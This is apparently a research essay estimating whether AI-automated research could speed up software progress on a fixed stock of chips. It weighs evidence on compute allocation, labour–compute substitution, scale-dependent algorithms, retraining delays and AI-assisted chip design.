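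AI labour also depends on how much compute models need to run, and training efficiency is an imperfect guide to that. A company can train a small model on more data until it matches a larger one. The training may use more compute than before, but the small model needs less compute to run, so each chip can run more AI workers.

Epoch AI found that the price of running AI models at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. But prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or companies accept lower profits, so these figures overstate software progress.

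Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of hardware from the 3.2-fold estimate in the table. They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is the closest of the estimates to the number of equally able workers per chip, but it covers few models and a short period. A small model that answers science questions as well as an older, larger one may still be worse at research that takes days.

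Tadepalli combines this estimate with three estimates for training and arrives at 2.5-fold a year, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. If the supply of chips that run AI workers also grows 2.5-fold a year, AI labour outgrows it across the whole range, growing nearly fourfold a year at the bottom and about 19-fold at the top.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations of a software intelligence explosion, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth did. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so these percentages show how much the growth of AI labour matters when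 chips for experiments are not a constraint.

### How companies divide their chips

A company needs chips to run AI workers, but also to run experiments, train the models it releases and serve the customers whose payments fund the rest of its work.

The best published figures on this division are for OpenAI in 2024. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute, with $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for running models. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of the research compute went to the final training runs of released models. Together these figures imply that roughly 64% of all the compute went to experiments, 7% to final training runs and 29% to running models, mostly for customers. The experiments include training models that OpenAI never released. Estimates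 for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models, show a similar balance between experiments and final training.

None of these figures shows how much compute AI researchers use. In 2024 they would have used very little, and Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much companies now spend on running models for research. OpenAI's own report gives some indication of this spending. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. As an illustration, if an organisation of 1,000 people averaged $2,000 a day each, it would use about $730 million a year, or less than 2% of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter.

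If the share is that small, AI labour can for a time grow much faster than either chips or software would allow, because a company can take chips from other uses. This may already be happening. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, again at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, a use that started with 2% of a company's compute would take up all of it in less than six months, if prices and total compute stayed the same. The doubling must therefore slow soon, and after that AI labour can grow only as fast as chips and software together.

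Companies can move chips between research projects quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers put more chips into work on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Taking chips from paying customers would be harder. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that a shortage was probably near, because demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A company that gives more chips to research during a shortage loses revenue that could pay for more chips.

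The trade-off between AI workers and experiments is more direct. Suppose the company in the earlier example starts with 100,000 chips, using 50,000 for experiments, 30,000 for customers, 10,000 for training and 10,000 for its 100,000 AI workers. If it moves 10,000 chips from experiments to AI workers, it doubles its AI labour but cuts experiment compute by a fifth, so each AI worker has 40% as much experiment compute as before.

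The company could also use better software to free chips for experiments. If each chip can run three times as many workers, the original 100,000 workers need only about 3,300 chips instead of 10,000, and the other 6,700 can go to experiments. That raises experiment compute by only 13%, because AI workers used a small share of the chips. Using the same improvement to run more workers would triple AI labour.

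## Whether more AI researchers help when experiments need chips

The condition r > 1 comes from a model in which labour is the only input to research, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls that assumption critical. If research also needs experiments, a company that adds AI researchers without adding chips gains less than the model predicts. How much less depends on how well extra thinking can replace the experiments it can't run.

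### Substitutes, complements and a ceiling on speed

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, it is:

F = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is effective research effort, which takes the place of R in the Jones equation. K is experiment compute, L is labour, and α (alpha) is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ (rho), which can be any number up to 1, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Many economists instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ).

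If ρ is above 0, so that σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, like bakers and ovens. A bakery with one oven gets more bread from a second baker and perhaps a third, but the oven limits how much any number of bakers can produce. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes F = K^α · L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and each doubling of labour raises effort by the same percentage, however much labour there already is.

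In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through a case in which labour and compute are complements. Both start at 1 with equal weights, and ρ is −0.2. If labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.4. The weighted average of the two terms falls to 0.7, and raising that to the power −5 gives a research effort of about 6. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero and the average to 0.5, so effort approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Research speed is effort raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, research can never go more than 32 times as fast as at the start without more chips. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, the maximum is less than 6 times.

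The ceiling depends strongly on ρ. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level when labour grows but experiment compute does not.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
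| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI had argued for a low maximum speed by analogy with US manufacturing, where one study estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed of about six times the starting pace. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between about 2 and 100 times the starting pace.

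### How scarce experiments raise the threshold for r

Even without a ceiling, fixed experiment compute makes acceleration harder. Suppose the Cobb-Douglas formula holds and labour's exponent, 1−α, is 0.55. Doubling AI labour then raises research effort by 46% instead of 100%. With the number of AI researchers again proportional to A, the Jones equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(0.55λ−β)

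Growth speeds up only if 0.55λ is larger than β, so r (λ/β) must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. In the earlier example, with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and r = 2, successive doublings of software efficiency took 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. With λ multiplied by 0.55, they take 12, 11.6, 11.2 and 10.8 months. With an r of 1.4, the estimate for computer vision, progress would slow down.

Company budgets give a rough idea of the real exponent, because a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. In a 2025 essay, Ho and Whitfill start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute's share is 59% on those figures, and about 75% after including staff equity and leaving out people who do no research. They settle on two thirds for compute and one third for labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate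 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

With a labour exponent of one third, r has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill equivalently divide every estimate of r by three and keep the threshold at 1. Their proxy for research effort combines OpenAI's compute, which grew about 3.7-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT, with its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold. If software efficiency tripled each year, r is just under 1 before the adjustment and about 0.3 after it. Their estimates based on the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9 before the adjustment and from 0.4 to 0.6 after it.

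This adjustment can change a forecast of accelerating progress into one of slowing progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses published estimates without the adjustment. It calculates that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation would take 4.5 months and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, making progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If labour's exponent were one third, the same figures would make each doubling take 46% longer than the one before, and the first four would take 4.5, 6.6, 9.6 and 13.9 months.

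The exponent is uncertain. Epoch AI's higher estimate of OpenAI's spending on research compute would give compute an even larger share. But the exponents can be inferred from budgets only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If OpenAI could not find enough excellent researchers at any salary, estimates based on its budget understate how much extra labour would help.

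If labour and compute are complements, the r needed for acceleration also rises as labour grows. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, an extra 1% of labour adds 0.5% to effort at the start, but only about 0.2% once labour has grown 1,000-fold. The threshold therefore starts at 2 and rises to 3.5 after labour has grown 100-fold and 5 after 1,000-fold. A field with an r of 4 would speed up until it had about 240 times its original labour, and then slow down.

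### Opposite answers from the same companies

Budgets show how much companies spend on researchers and compute but not how easily one can replace the other. To estimate that, Whitfill and Wu examined how companies responded as prices changed. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for research and training.

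Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over this period. If its relative price halves and σ is 0.5, a company that minimises its costs uses 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute falls relative to wages. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, and its spending on compute doubles relative to wages. The companies in the data increased their spending on compute relative to wages, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and an r above 1 is once again enough for an intelligence explosion.

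Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow with the models being improved. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a company may need to test it at close to full size. They replaced raw research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its latest training runs. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests.

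The change reverses the price trend. If chips halve in price while training runs become four times as large, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies did not replace them with labour, so the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of full-size experiments also rises. An explosion would then require discoveries to get so much easier over time that even a fixed human staff could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

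The second estimate depends heavily on the assumption that every company divided its compute in the same way every year. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for this division, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. As a result, the number of full-size experiments in their data never changes, and they can estimate σ only from changes in staff numbers. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio has changed a lot. Epoch AI's estimate of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 suggests a research-to-training ratio of 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 3, although the two figures may classify unreleased models differently.

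The first estimate is also sensitive to the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is just below 1, on the side of complements, and its margin of error includes 1. They also note that if the first model were right, adding the size of training runs to it should not have changed its result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

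### Whether researchers could get by with fewer chips

Much therefore depends on whether useful experiments must keep growing with training runs. Davidson argues that researchers may be able to learn from tests that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. He points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly full size, yet software progress did not slow. Cunningham and colleagues' growth rates support the claim that training runs grew faster than the compute supply. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while a recent estimate for AI chips is about 3.3-fold a year.

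That history is strong evidence against the strictest form of the objection, in which progress is impossible without more full-size experiments. It is weaker evidence about a company whose chip stock has stopped growing, because total experiment compute and the number of researchers were both rising quickly throughout the period, and some improvements produce large gains only in large training runs. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. Extrapolation would also have to keep improving, because a single gain does not change the condition for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model, even if a company learns as much from tests a thousandth of the size and so can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments.

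Better researchers could also get more from each experiment by having better ideas, designing tests more carefully and stopping failures early. Economists estimate ρ from the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster, so Davidson expects their estimates to exaggerate the bottleneck. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can already beat human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work. But the gains from choosing experiments well are limited. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, knowing in advance which one would make the same chips at most 20 times as productive, and larger gains would require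 better ideas.

Davidson's strongest reply is that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. An improvement that lets each chip run twice as many AI researchers may also let it run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If both inputs double whenever A doubles, research effort doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. The threshold for r then returns to 1 even if labour and experiments are complements, and the threefold cut disappears.

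Nobody knows how much of the progress in software carries over to experiments. Suppose labour's exponent is one third and the number of experiments a chip can run doubles only once for every two doublings in the number of AI researchers. The threshold is then 1.5, compared with 1 without any adjustment and 2 if experiments per chip grew only a quarter as fast as the number of AI researchers. If labour and experiments are complements, the one that grows more slowly eventually determines the pace. If experiments must match the newest training run, better software doesn't let a chip run more of them, because the company uses that software to train a more capable model and then needs correspondingly more capable test models. It could avoid this for a time by keeping its models' ability constant and reducing the computing power they need, but it would then gain more AI researchers, not better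 ones.

Some research needs few large experiments. Davidson gives the example of building better tools around a finished model, and suggests that a company would shift its effort towards whatever work made the best use of abundant AI labour. Labour and capital seem easier to substitute for each other over long periods than short ones, and Davidson borrows Charles Jones's explanation that firms eventually invent methods suited to the inputs they have. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. But inventing a new way to do research may itself require experiments, and work that needs little compute may run out of improvements sooner than the rest.

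### How far to trust the formula

Davidson also doubts that a formula fitted to factories applies to AI research. Economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by many factors of ten. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. These are good reasons to distrust a ceiling of six taken from manufacturing, but the same doubt applies to the Cobb-Douglas formula (ρ = 0), which allows unlimited gains. Doubling labour raises effort by 40% if ρ is −0.2 and by 41% if ρ is 0, a difference that would be hard to detect in data with only twofold variation. With a million times the labour, effort rises 24-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 1,000-fold if ρ is 0.

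Davidson bases his range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, on judgement. He thought through what unlimited AI labour could do and talked to AI researchers about it. He concluded that a maximum speed below ten times today's was implausible and that one below 30 times was somewhat implausible, then worked out which values of ρ would produce higher maximums. Because the range depends on his view of how much AI labour could achieve, it is not independent evidence for that view. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

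Davidson says the choice of ρ within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, it appears to matter sooner. When labour has grown 1,000-fold, effort has risen 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only tenfold if ρ is −0.2. In the second case, r would already have to exceed 5 for progress to keep speeding up. Research ten times as fast would still be a dramatic change. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

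### Experiments on the research process

The effects of researchers and chips are hard to separate in historical data, because AI companies added both at the same time. This is also why people dispute how much of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 came from extra computing power. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose controlled experiments. One would give researchers randomly sized compute budgets and compare how many software improvements they find. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs keep their advantage in larger ones. They also want to measure how much software progress comes from better data.

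Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying how much labour and experiment compute teams inside AI companies get. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human researchers. An even cheaper option would be to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

The survey could help estimate the weights on labour and compute, but not whether there is a ceiling, because no manager could reliably tell a 40% gain from a 41% gain. AI agents allow much larger differences. Suppose one team has 10 agents and another has 1,000, both with the same experiment compute, and that labour and compute are in balance for the smaller team. The larger team's effort should be about six times as great if ρ is −0.2 and ten times if ρ is 0.

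Duplicated work could hide this difference, since 1,000 agents that repeat one another's ideas would also make disappointing progress. A third team with 1,000 agents and 100 times the compute would help separate the two causes. If it also progressed slowly, duplication would be the more likely explanation. If it did far better than the team that had only extra agents, experiments would be the scarce input.

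Such a trial could use small models, but then it could not test whether experiments must grow with training runs. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading company's full training run, so very few organisations could do it.

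## Improvements that depend on ever larger training runs

A fixed stock of chips limits training runs as well as experiments. In the Jones equation, software efficiency is a single number, A, that multiplies a company's computing power. But some of the most important improvements save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. Those savings stop growing if training runs stay the same size.

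### Savings that grow with the training run

Researchers compare training methods by their scaling curves, which show how a model's prediction errors fall as training compute increases. Suppose a new method makes fewer errors than an old one, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts the errors of both by the same percentage. The new method then saves the same fraction of compute in runs of every size, so the improvement is scale-independent. If the new method's errors fall by a larger percentage, the saving grows with the size of the run, and the improvement is scale-dependent.

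The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the main example. It replaced the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. A Transformer can refer directly to any earlier word. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at a range of sizes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable error (the error a perfect model would not make) and about 19% of the Transformer's.

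Because of that difference in slope, the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of training compute. A Transformer needed an eighth of the compute to match an LSTM trained with about 10^16 arithmetic operations, and one twenty-ninth to match an LSTM trained with 100 times as much. Extending the curves gives a saving of about 77-fold for the larger training runs of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. The saving grew over those six years because companies trained larger models.

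### How much past progress depended on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To explain that estimate, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, with 3.6 million adjustable numbers (parameters), and swapped its components one at a time for older or alternative versions. The components included the formula each artificial neuron applies, the way the model represents word order, and the rule that adjusts the parameters during training. Most of the newer versions saved less than half of the compute. When the researchers reversed four of the changes together, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one, rather than the 3.55 times expected from multiplying their separate effects.

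They then trained families of models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters to see which changes affected the slope. Only the move from LSTMs to Transformers made a large difference. The old-style and modern Transformers had nearly the same slope, and changing the adjustment rule had little effect. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) likewise finds almost identical slopes for different adjustment rules at large scale.

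Another gain that depends on scale comes from balancing model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised companies to use most of any extra compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, a model would be about 5.4 times as large but train on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. The older advice does little harm in moderate runs, but the imbalance worsens as runs grow. Correcting it reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7 at the scale of 2023 training runs, according to a calculation from published formulas.

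Gundlach and colleagues account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The Transformer contributed 8.5 of these doublings, the better balance between model size and data contributed 1.9, and everything else contributed only 1.4. A developer whose training runs had stayed at 10^16 operations might have gained only 20-fold in total, or 4.3 doublings.

These totals are rough because the training runs of 2023 were more than 10,000 times as large as the ones in the experiments. If the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers were 25% smaller or larger, the 3,360-fold gain would fall to 485-fold or rise to almost 36,000-fold. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range. But the result depends mostly on a single invention, so it is weak evidence about how often future improvements will depend on scale.

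James Tillman argues in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the study may even understate the role of scale, because it assumes a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. One other study puts the saving at sevenfold for runs of 10^22 operations and another at 20-fold for runs of 10^20, and both find that it grows with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests several newer methods, including growing a large model out of a smaller one instead of starting from scratch, and also finds savings that increase with compute.

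Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce its successes, but Tillman found no clean measurement of this. He also cites data filtering as an exception to the pattern. Filtering out poor training data helps in small runs, but with enough compute it may be better not to filter.

### What happens to r when training runs stop growing

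Suppose software efficiency has doubled every 8 months, but half of those doublings happened only because training runs were growing. With runs of a fixed size, the same research would double efficiency every 16 months. Research effort would have grown just as fast, so r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, would be half the original estimate.

Davidson uses this halving as an illustration in Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, and concludes that it "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". If r is 1.4, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9.8 and 8.1 months. Halving the rate of progress lowers r to 0.7, and the same three doublings take 24, 32 and 44 months. Progress would still accelerate only if the original estimate of r were above 2. This correction would apply even if experiments needed no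 compute, so it is separate from the shortage of experiment compute.

Tillman's calculation gives some support for a halving. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, he compares efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025, which were 21,400-fold with growing training runs and 155-fold with runs fixed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing runs and about every 13 months with fixed ones. Even the smaller gain comes almost entirely from the Transformer.

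But the answer depends on the size at which the runs are fixed, as Forethought acknowledges. A run of 10^18 operations is tiny by current standards. If researchers had been able to do runs of 2023's size in 2017, the Transformer would have delivered its 350-fold saving at once. A company that stopped adding chips would likewise start with very large runs. Its existing improvements would no longer become more valuable as runs grew, but new ones could still be worth a great deal at that size.

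The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is evidence against a correction as large as a half. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing to this gain. And because the target stayed the same, the training runs that reached it became smaller. Some of the gain may have come from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and progress towards GPT-2's level may be a poor guide to progress at the frontier. Still, the fall shows that software can improve quickly without larger runs.

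Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs, and they describe an extreme model of what could follow, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software efficiency and training compute. If training compute is 1,000 units, raising software efficiency from 100 to 1,000 makes capability ten times as high. Raising it further adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

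They also reply that past methods may suit large runs because researchers expected runs to keep growing. Those researchers had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed amount of compute, but AI researchers with no new chips would have a strong reason to. Academic groups, which cannot afford large runs, already do some work of this kind. The reply is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain undiscovered, and the search for them would have to be about as productive as past research for r to stay the same.

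Scale also affects which improvements researchers notice. A company with limited compute could discard a scale-dependent method because it saves little in a small run or makes a small model worse. Tillman suggests that growing compute makes such methods easier to find, and that by now even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. Small tests can still show that a method improves faster with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's advantage with models of fewer than 30 million parameters, although they could not say precisely how large the advantage would become.

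Tillman also gives a reason scale dependence might make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new kinds of improvement possible, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers will find at the next level. An explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 operations could use methods that are useless at 10^27. This possibility makes an explosion harder both to predict and to rule out, but it is not evidence that such methods exist.

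Eth and Davidson already allowed for some of this when they lowered their range for r to between 0.5 and 2. One reason Forethought gave was that researchers might have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of compute. Halving that range again would therefore count part of the effect twice.

### The time each training run takes

Even if improvements come quickly, a better model cannot contribute to research until its training run ends. This delay matters more as research speeds up. A three-month run makes a one-year cycle of software improvement 25% longer, but it makes a one-month cycle four times as long.

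A company can shorten a training run by giving up some of the gain in capability. In Forethought's example, a company whose runs take two months makes training 30 times more efficient. It could use a threefold gain to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. Companies already balance cost against speed when they choose how long to train, and very fast progress would favour shorter runs, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

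Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (Forethought, 2025), a companion to his report with Eth, estimates how much this trade slows acceleration. His central assumption is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining requires a sixth doubling to make training runs half as long, so acceleration takes about 20% longer but does not stop. In the Jones equation with λ equal to 1, this is like lowering r from 1.25 to 1.2, a much smaller change than halving it. The delay is proportionally greater if progress would otherwise accelerate very sharply. If the pace would double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining raises the requirement from one doubling to two.

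The estimate assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while software efficiency is doubling every month and training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in his model. In practice, efficiency would reach some limit that the model leaves out.

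| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, but progress still accelerates in every case. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs take a month or less by the time it starts, or companies can improve models substantially without retraining them. Companies can already make some improvements this way, using better tools, short additional training and methods that make a finished model cheaper to run. Building new models from old ones might also save time.

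Both calculations could overestimate how far training runs can shrink. They assume that halving a run's compute also halves its duration, which requires the chips to do enough of the training in parallel. Forethought warns that if they cannot, the delay could be much larger. Halving a three-month run six times would use up a 64-fold gain in efficiency and shorten the run to about a day and a half.

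Shorter runs also reduce the savings from improvements that work best in large runs, because on a fixed stock of chips, a run that lasts a sixty-fourth as long uses a sixty-fourth of the training compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, reducing the Transformer's training compute about 27-fold cut its advantage over the LSTM from 29-fold to 8-fold. Davidson's 20% estimate does not include this loss.

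## Whether AI could get more computing power from existing chip factories

AI could add to the stock of chips without new factories. Through the chip technology loop, it could design better chips, though existing factories would still have to make them. It could also help those factories get more working chips out of the same machines. The case for a chip limit assumes that AI can't add to the stock quickly.

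### From a design to a working chip

To design a chip, engineers turn a plain-language specification into hardware code, which describes what the circuits do, and then into the circuits themselves. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026), a review of how language models are used in chip design software, identifies keeping the meaning the same at every step as a central challenge.

| Stage | What happens | What takes the time |
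|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the processing units, memory and connections | Thinking |
| Hardware code | Engineers describe the circuits in a programming language | Thinking |
| Verification | Engineers simulate the design and look for errors | Thinking and computing |
| Layout | Engineers and software place the circuits and wires, and check their timing | Thinking and computing |
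| First silicon | The factory makes a small batch of chips | Physical waiting |
| Testing | Engineers run the samples and look for faults | Thinking and physical tests |
| Volume production | The factory makes chips in bulk, and companies package and install them | Physical waiting |

Mistakes are expensive to fix after "tape-out", when engineers send the finished layout to the factory. A correction can require another batch of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, and months of delay. AI that catches more errors before tape-out could therefore save time in the factory without speeding up any machine. Some later work can also start early. Synopsys (2026), which sells chip design tools, reports that the chip company AMD used machines that imitate a new AI chip's circuits to develop and test software for it well before the chip existed.

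The best-documented recent example is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, developed with the chip company Broadcom to run finished models. OpenAI (2026) says initial design to tape-out took nine months, which it believes is the fastest for any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual time at 18 to 24 months, often longer.

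These figures may not cover the same work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tape-out. By that count, the project may have been only two months faster than a quick conventional one. They agree that AI sped up the design but also credit heavy spending, pragmatic choices and an exceptionally strong team. Nobody has compared similar teams with and without AI.

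By their count, tape-out was around November 2025. Samples were running in OpenAI's laboratory by June 2026, and the company plans to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of the year, about 14 months after tape-out. That is longer than the design took. If the design had taken 21 months, the middle of the usual range, the whole project would have lasted 35 months instead of 23. More than halving the design time therefore shortened the project by only a third. Even if AI had finished the design in a day, the project would still have taken about 14 months.

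### What AI does in chip design now

AI's most valuable contributions so far are improvements to chip parts that human engineers designed. OpenAI described several in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* in November 2026. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the details. OpenAI began using GPT-4o, now an old model, on the Jalapeño chip in early 2025. One of the model's changes made a multiplier circuit about 15% smaller and cut its delay from two clock cycles to one. Overall, its changes reduced the circuit area of the chip's matrix unit, which does most of a language model's arithmetic, by about 10% and the area of its vector unit by about 13%. Tests of the finished silicon confirmed the improvements.

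OpenAI's models also rewrote hardware code for important parts of AMD's leading graphics chip, which AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area. The work took under five months, and OpenAI estimates it would normally take about a year. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture. Gains on its next main processor were below 10%.

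AI agents can also produce whole designs, though only of much simpler chips. According to devtake, an agent took VerCore, a basic processor, from specification to layout in 12 hours. VerCore's benchmark score is similar to that of a low-end Intel processor from 2011, and nobody has manufactured it. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), agents completed the layout and post-layout simulations of three circuits that mix analogue and digital signals. Analogue layout had been a weak point for language models, but the researchers used SKY130, a manufacturing process far older than those used for AI chips.

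A more ambitious design is Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture that a startup's AI agents created from scratch. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that it achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor that runs instructions strictly in order. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on 15 programs that AI had not tuned for it. These results come from simulation, and a simple processor is easier to beat than a leading AI chip.

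Reliability still limits how much chip design work engineers can hand over to AI. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* finds that hardware code that models write directly from a specification often doesn't work correctly. The method, as well as the model, affects how well the hardware performs. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote in a higher-level language, used a compiler to translate the result into hardware code, and then refined that code. On 11 tasks, the resulting hardware was on average 2.6 times as fast as hardware from agents that wrote the code directly. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that commercial agents also depend on established design tools.

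Chip companies are adopting these agents quickly. Electronics360's *ChipAgents garners 120 chip deployments for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 semiconductor companies use one startup's system. Cadence, a large maker of design tools, advertises that its own agent gives a tenfold productivity gain in the early stages of design and verification (Benson, *Cadence Unwraps Agentic AI Super Agent for Chip Design and Verification*, 2026). If those stages took half of a 21-month project and went ten times as fast, the project would still take more than 11 months.

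AI also writes faster programs for existing chips. OpenAI's coding agent wrote new versions of some of the low-level programs that run a language model on the Jalapeño chip. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the new versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. Such gains already count towards software efficiency, so counting them as chip progress too would be double counting.

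### How much more a factory could produce

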